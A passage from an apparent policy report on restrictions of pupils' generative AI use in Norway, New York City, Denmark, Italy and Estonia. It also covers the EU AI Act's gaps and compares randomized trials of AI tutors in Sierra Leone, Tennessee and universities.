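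The High-Level Expert Group on AI came closer to what was missing by asking organisations to look for negative effects and report them. In ALTAI, it also asked whether outsiders can report possible biases. DUO could have answered yes, since anyone could write to it and several people did. It would have been more useful to ask how many such reports the organisation received last year and what it did with them.

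The experts' rule on trade-offs applies to how DUO will choose which students to check. Random checks treat all students alike, but inspectors visit far more innocent students for each case of fraud they find. The ministry therefore wants a new risk-based method, which it was still developing in April 2026. It has promised to have independent experts test the new algorithm, to check whether the proposed criteria correlate with migration background, and to repeat the testing periodically once the method is in use. It has not said how large a difference between groups it would accept. Under the trade-off rule, the minister would have to set that limit, record the reasons for it and answer for the choice.

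## Chatbots used by pupils: the restrictions in Norway and New York

DUO's risk score, Ofqual's model and Turnitin's detector were all used to judge students. When a pupil has a chatbot write her essay, nobody is judging her, and the likely harm is that she doesn't learn to write. In 2026 several governments thought this harm serious enough to restrict generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for younger pupils.

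### Norway's recommendations

On 19 June 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, presented what Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) calls a near ban on AI for elementary school pupils. The measure is formally softer than a ban because it consists of national recommendations. The government told its education directorate to send these to schools and specified what they must contain, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, a news agency report on the government's press release.

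| School years | Ages | What the recommendations must say |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 6–13 | For the most part, pupils get no access to AI |
| 8–10 | 13–16 | Pupils may use it gradually and carefully, once their teachers have the competence |
| Upper secondary | 16–19 | Pupils should learn to use it in ways that prepare them for further study and work |

Norway's limits for the youngest pupils were to start with the school year in late August, according to *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools* (Jungco, 2026). Pupils who need AI-based tools for their teaching can keep using them. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said good AI can help with language teaching and individually adapted lessons.

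The directorate's earlier advice, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (Utdanningsdirektoratet, 2024), let the bodies that run schools, mostly municipalities, judge whether an AI tool suited their pupils. The default for the first seven years of school is now that pupils don't use these tools. But this is still advice, and the phrase "for the most part" leaves head teachers room to argue for exceptions. Nobody can check whether the condition for years 8 to 10 is met until the directorate has described what competence teachers need, which the government also asked it to do.

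Støre's main reason was that uncritical use of generative AI makes pupils more likely to skip important steps in learning, at a time when Norwegian results are falling. One in four pupils reads below the level the OECD considers the minimum for further schooling and work. The decline began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so chatbots can't have started it. Nordtun's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the scores. She said the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use AI well, and that Norway should not repeat its mistake of handing out digital devices uncritically.

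Critics objected to the measure for opposite reasons. Ola Svenneby, a Conservative member of parliament, called the government surprisingly passive, since parliament had unanimously asked for age-appropriate guidelines in May. That request came from a proposal about cheating, Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*, which also sought a secure browser for written tests and changes to exams. The largest teachers' union wanted clearer national guidelines but considered it very intrusive to remove AI for every primary pupil. In a 2025 survey, 65% of primary heads said their pupils used AI, so the recommendations will change practice in many classrooms if schools follow them.

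Denmark followed on 25 November with guidelines that pupils should not use generative AI in schoolwork before year 7, and then only where it helps them learn the subject. They should start learning about the technology in years 4 to 6. The education ministry also published a survey of pupils in years 6 and 8, reported in Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026). It found that 44% used AI for school tasks in class or at home. Of these users, 23%, or about one in ten of all pupils surveyed, had it answer a task they did not solve themselves.

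### New York City's moratorium

New York City went further, because its school system runs the schools and can remove software from them. On 2 September 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a moratorium on pupils' own use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of enrolment, from classes for two-year-olds to the eighth grade (ages 13 to 14). Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, are banned in every grade.

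The city had been much more permissive until then. Its "traffic light" guidance classed uses of AI as barred, allowed with caution or allowed, and put student use in a vague middle tier, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026). In April a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations had asked for a five-year moratorium in all grades, including high school. Supporters of AI in schools think even a one-year moratorium will harm students.

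The exceptions are assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, tools for pupils learning English, and career courses such as computer science. Every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its bias and its risks. Up to 50,000 high school students, about one in six, can also join one of five pilots. A school can enter at most five classes, and a trained teacher has to supervise all use. The weekly times come from the school system's policy page, which Samuels introduces in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

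| Pilot | What students do | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and back up claims with evidence, in English classes | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in mathematics, never as homework | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher chose | 20–40 minutes |
| Playlab | Work with apps made for one assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes |
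| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI project on a problem in their community | One lesson |

Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human contact and have to struggle with hard problems on their own. He also rejected the technology industry's claim that AI in early education is inevitable. According to Samuels' page, generative AI can be wrong or biased and makes it easier for students to skip the thinking they need to do.

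The moratorium meets the definition of an operational requirement better than Norway's recommendations do. It has a start date and a clear scope, and staff can look up on an internal portal whether the city has approved a tool. The city's plan for learning from the year is weaker. The Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of parents, students, teachers and experts, must deliver its recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. The city was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots when it published the policy. Any high school may apply, so the pilot schools will probably be more interested in AI than the rest, and a simple comparison between the two groups would be misleading. If more schools apply than the city can take, it could easily choose among them by lottery and get a fair comparison.

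The city's review of software also covers only privacy and security so far. According to Samuels' page, checks of bias and teaching quality will come later. The five pilot tools have therefore passed a formal test of how they handle data, but not yet one of how well they teach.

### Consent in Italy, free chatbots in Estonia

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 covers children's use of AI both at home and at school. A child under 14 needs a parent's consent to use AI. From 14, minors can consent to the processing of their own data, provided the information about it is easy to find and understand. At home this gives parents a say, although the rule depends on companies checking ages. In the classroom it raises the problem that the Swedish and Italian data protection authorities found with consent to facial recognition, because a child whose parent refuses may have to sit out the lesson.

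In February 2025, Estonia's government announced AI Leap, a programme with private partners to give pupils free access to leading chatbots and to train their teachers. It was due to start that September with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. These pupils are about 16 to 18, and Norway's government also wants pupils of that age to learn to use AI, so Estonia's policy for them is closer to Norway's than to New York's. In New York, a 16-year-old gets two lessons about AI a year and, if her school joins a pilot, usually less than an hour of AI use a week.

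Other governments fall in between. *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport, describes principles that help schools write their own rules but do not require them to. The United Arab Emirates is making AI a compulsory subject, which The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* contrasts with Norway's approach. A country can make AI a compulsory subject and still restrict its use, because pupils can learn how a chatbot works without using one for their essays. Denmark's guidelines for years 4 to 6 combine the two.

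### Why the AI Act hardly covers pupils' own use

The EU's AI Act regulates AI used on pupils more than AI used by them, as Stan (2026) points out in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, ordinary tutoring is not on the high-risk list. So from December 2027, a school that uses a chatbot to mark a pupil's final essay will have many high-risk duties, but a school that lets the same chatbot write the pupil's practice essays will have none.

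A few rules still protect pupils, though none of them addresses whether using a chatbot makes pupils learn less. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and the Act forbids AI that exploits children's vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm. The GDPR applies to pupils' data.

There are two decent reasons for the gap. The Act classifies systems by the decisions people make with them, and a pupil's growing dependence on a chatbot involves no decision that she could appeal against. The EU treaties also leave the content of teaching to the member states, so a rule on when children may use chatbots in class is properly a national matter. In draft conclusions of April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) nevertheless noted concerns that AI could undermine the independence of teachers and pupils, and that reliance on generative AI could gradually weaken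 critical thinking.

New York City restricts the AI tools that pupils use and also forbids staff to use AI for grading, behaviour monitoring, placement, promotion, graduation and other decisions about students. EU law permits most of these staff uses under strict conditions. New York's rule is simpler for teachers to follow, but it also denies them tools that might mark more consistently than they do.

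### What the trials found

Researchers reported gains from AI tutors in several trials in 2026, but their size varied greatly. They measured these gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Learners | How they used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over | In pairs, in lessons that the teacher led | +0.26 SD in mathematics over eight weeks |
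| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools | During daily practice, when they chose to ask for help | +0.06 to 0.08 SD in mathematics over a school year |
| Instructor-designed AI | Classes at 19 universities | Tools that their own instructors designed | +0.32 SD in exam-style tests |

Google DeepMind announced the Sierra Leone result on 9 June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), describes the trial, which took place in 12 schools. Researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to lead students to an answer. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. In the Gemini classes, the teacher introduced the aim, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, the class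 discussed the work, and the teacher summed up. These lessons took up 90 minutes a week, half of the mathematics lesson time, for eight weeks. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

The researchers put the gain at more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans and results, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests. This loss of pupils could distort the result if weaker pupils dropped out of one group more than the other. Google was also testing its own product, although the independent tests and the registered plan limit how much it could have biased the result in its favour.

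Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning site Khan Academy, helped pupils in Tennessee much less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in which randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set to coach pupils instead of giving them answers. According to the abstract, a full year of active participation would have produced a gain of about 0.14 SD, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

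University students gained too, by 0.32 SD in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). The researchers compared the change from earlier years in classes with and without AI, mostly using supervised exams on paper. This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is that teachers in Sierra Leone decided that pupils would use the tutor, while pupils in Tennessee had to turn to Khanmigo themselves. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the planned 12 hours, and only 5% of their conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. In Tennessee, nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". In a Stanford centre's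 earlier study of another tutoring program, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected an hour. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

The comparison groups also differed. Khan Academy already sets exercises and corrects them, so there was less for an AI tutor to add. In Sierra Leone, the comparison was with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. Some of the gain there may come from the devices, the work in pairs or the structured lesson plan. The trial cannot separate their effects from Gemini's, and the researchers describe the programme as a combination of all of them.

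Pupils' starting level may explain much of the remaining difference between the two trials. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's first test score. If the average pupil gained 0.26 SD, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06 SD and a pupil one above about 0.45 SD. The Tennessee trial was for pupils who were behind in mathematics, and they gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two trials conflict less than their headline figures do.

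The gain at the 19 universities, like the one in Sierra Leone, came where instructors shaped how their students used AI, in this case by designing the tools. The exams were meant to be AI-proof, so students who had come to depend on the tools would have done badly. The gain is therefore some evidence, at least for university students, against the loss of ability that UNESCO warns of in paragraph 104.

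*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a much larger trial in the same Tennessee district, which randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils to either AI help or ordinary computer-based help in mathematics. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. The value of this trade-off depends on whether the lesson is meant to build understanding or fluency.

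AI can match a human tutor under good conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. It counted any difference below 0.25 SD as equivalent, a generous margin that is about the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone. People preparing for graduate school are also the keen students Oreopoulos had in mind.

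None of these trials included children under about 11, so they provide no evidence for most of the ages the Norwegian recommendations concern. New York's moratorium also covers grades 6 to 8, the middle-school years in which the trials in Tennessee and Sierra Leone took place. It would have forbidden those lessons in New York this year.

### Proportionality and human agency

Two provisions of UNESCO's Recommendation are relevant to pupils' use of chatbots: the principle of proportionality in paragraph 26 and the clause in paragraph 104 on not reducing cognitive abilities. Both concern the results of using a chatbot, so a school would have to know what the chatbot adds and what pupils can still do without it.

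The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote its requirement of human agency and oversight mainly about control. People should be able to make informed decisions about an AI system, and the experts described three levels of oversight:

- A person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The closest example is a British trial with 165 pupils, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), in which expert tutors revised each message the AI drafted until they would have sent it themselves.
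- A person monitors the system while it runs. A teacher in Sierra Leone who walked round the class did this, but only roughly. The 24 classes and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, which comes to more than 200 per class per lesson, so nobody could have read them all as they appeared.
- A person decides when and how to use the system, and may decide against using it at all. A city that removes chatbots from its primary schools is exercising oversight of this kind.

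The EU text is weaker where pupils choose to use chatbots themselves. A fifteen-year-old who understands what a chatbot does and has it write her essay has made an informed choice and kept control of the machine, but she has learned nothing about writing. ALTAI's question about over-reliance comes closer to the problem, though the expert group seems to have had in mind people who trust a wrong output. A pupil can also depend too heavily on a chatbot that is always right. UNESCO's wording covers her case, and so does the Council's phrase about independence, which treats agency as an ability that a school has to develop.

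However, the EU requirement is easier to apply than UNESCO's. Finding out whether a tool reduces a cognitive ability takes a ministry months of testing, but a parent can learn in one conversation whether a teacher sees what pupils ask the chatbot.

| Policy | UNESCO: proportionate use (26) | UNESCO: cognitive abilities (104) | EU: agency and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction for young pupils | Met, if pupils who need AI can keep it | Protected in school hours only | Adults keep control; pupils get no practice in choosing |
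| Supervised pilot | Met, if the school has compared the tool with a method that needs no AI | Testable, if the pilot includes a test without AI | Met best, if the class is small enough to supervise |
| Free supply | Hard to meet for every pupil and subject at once | Depends on how pupils use it | Much choice, little supervision outside class |

The free supply of chatbots is weakest on proportionality because a general chatbot has no single aim to judge it against. A ministry could fix this by listing the tasks for which teachers recommend the tool and reviewing the list each year. A restriction can also be disproportionate if it is too broad. UNESCO's principle of fairness calls for access regardless of disability, and both Norway and New York made exceptions for pupils who need AI tools.

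### The best case for each policy

The case for restriction is that mistakenly keeping chatbots from young pupils would do less harm than mistakenly allowing them. A seven-year-old who goes without a chatbot for a year loses little, even if it would have helped her, because she can learn to use one in an afternoon when she is older. If she uses one and doesn't learn to read well, the loss is much harder to make up. The restriction also costs little money and applies equally to well-equipped and poor schools. With no trials at that age, these reasons seem enough to justify the Norwegian limit, which ends at about 13, the minimum age UNESCO advises for using chatbots alone.

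The restrictions are weakest at home. In the WNYC radio episode *Why New York City Is Restricting Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools*, education reporter Jessica Gould discusses how hard the rules are to enforce once students leave the classroom. Danish pupils already use AI for homework, which rules for lessons don't prevent. Schools in Norway and New York could respond by having pupils do more of their writing in class, where a teacher can see who does it.

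Supervised use has the best evidence behind it. The largest gain among schoolchildren came from a programme in which trained teachers planned and led the lessons. The New York pilots resemble it more than their short weekly sessions suggest. Twenty minutes of Edia a week comes to 12 hours over a 36-week year, the total the researchers asked for in Sierra Leone. But stronger pupils gained most there, so a school that wants to help pupils who are behind should check their results separately. It would also need to test pupils, without the tool, some weeks after they stop using it, since a test right after eight weeks cannot show whether the gain lasts. Extending such pilots to grades 7 and 8 would be a reasonable next step for New York and easier to defend than another year of moratorium at that age.

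Supplying chatbots free makes most sense for pupils who already use them in large numbers. In Norway, 89% of lower secondary heads said their pupils used AI. A government that supplies the tool can negotiate what the company does with pupils' data, have the chatbot set up to coach rather than simply answer, and give pupils from poor families the same version as their classmates. Teachers can also plan assignments around a tool they know everyone has. Without such a programme, the company's ordinary terms apply and pupils get whichever version their families can afford.

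In the trials, access alone did little for most pupils in Tennessee, so teacher training is the part of Estonia's programme most worth protecting if money runs short. Because the programme started with two grades, the Estonian government could also compare those pupils with pupils in grades that didn't have it yet. New York has the same opportunity this year. Setting both groups an unaided essay and a mathematics paper before and after the first year would give the Estonian government better evidence on paragraph 104 than counting how many pupils log in.
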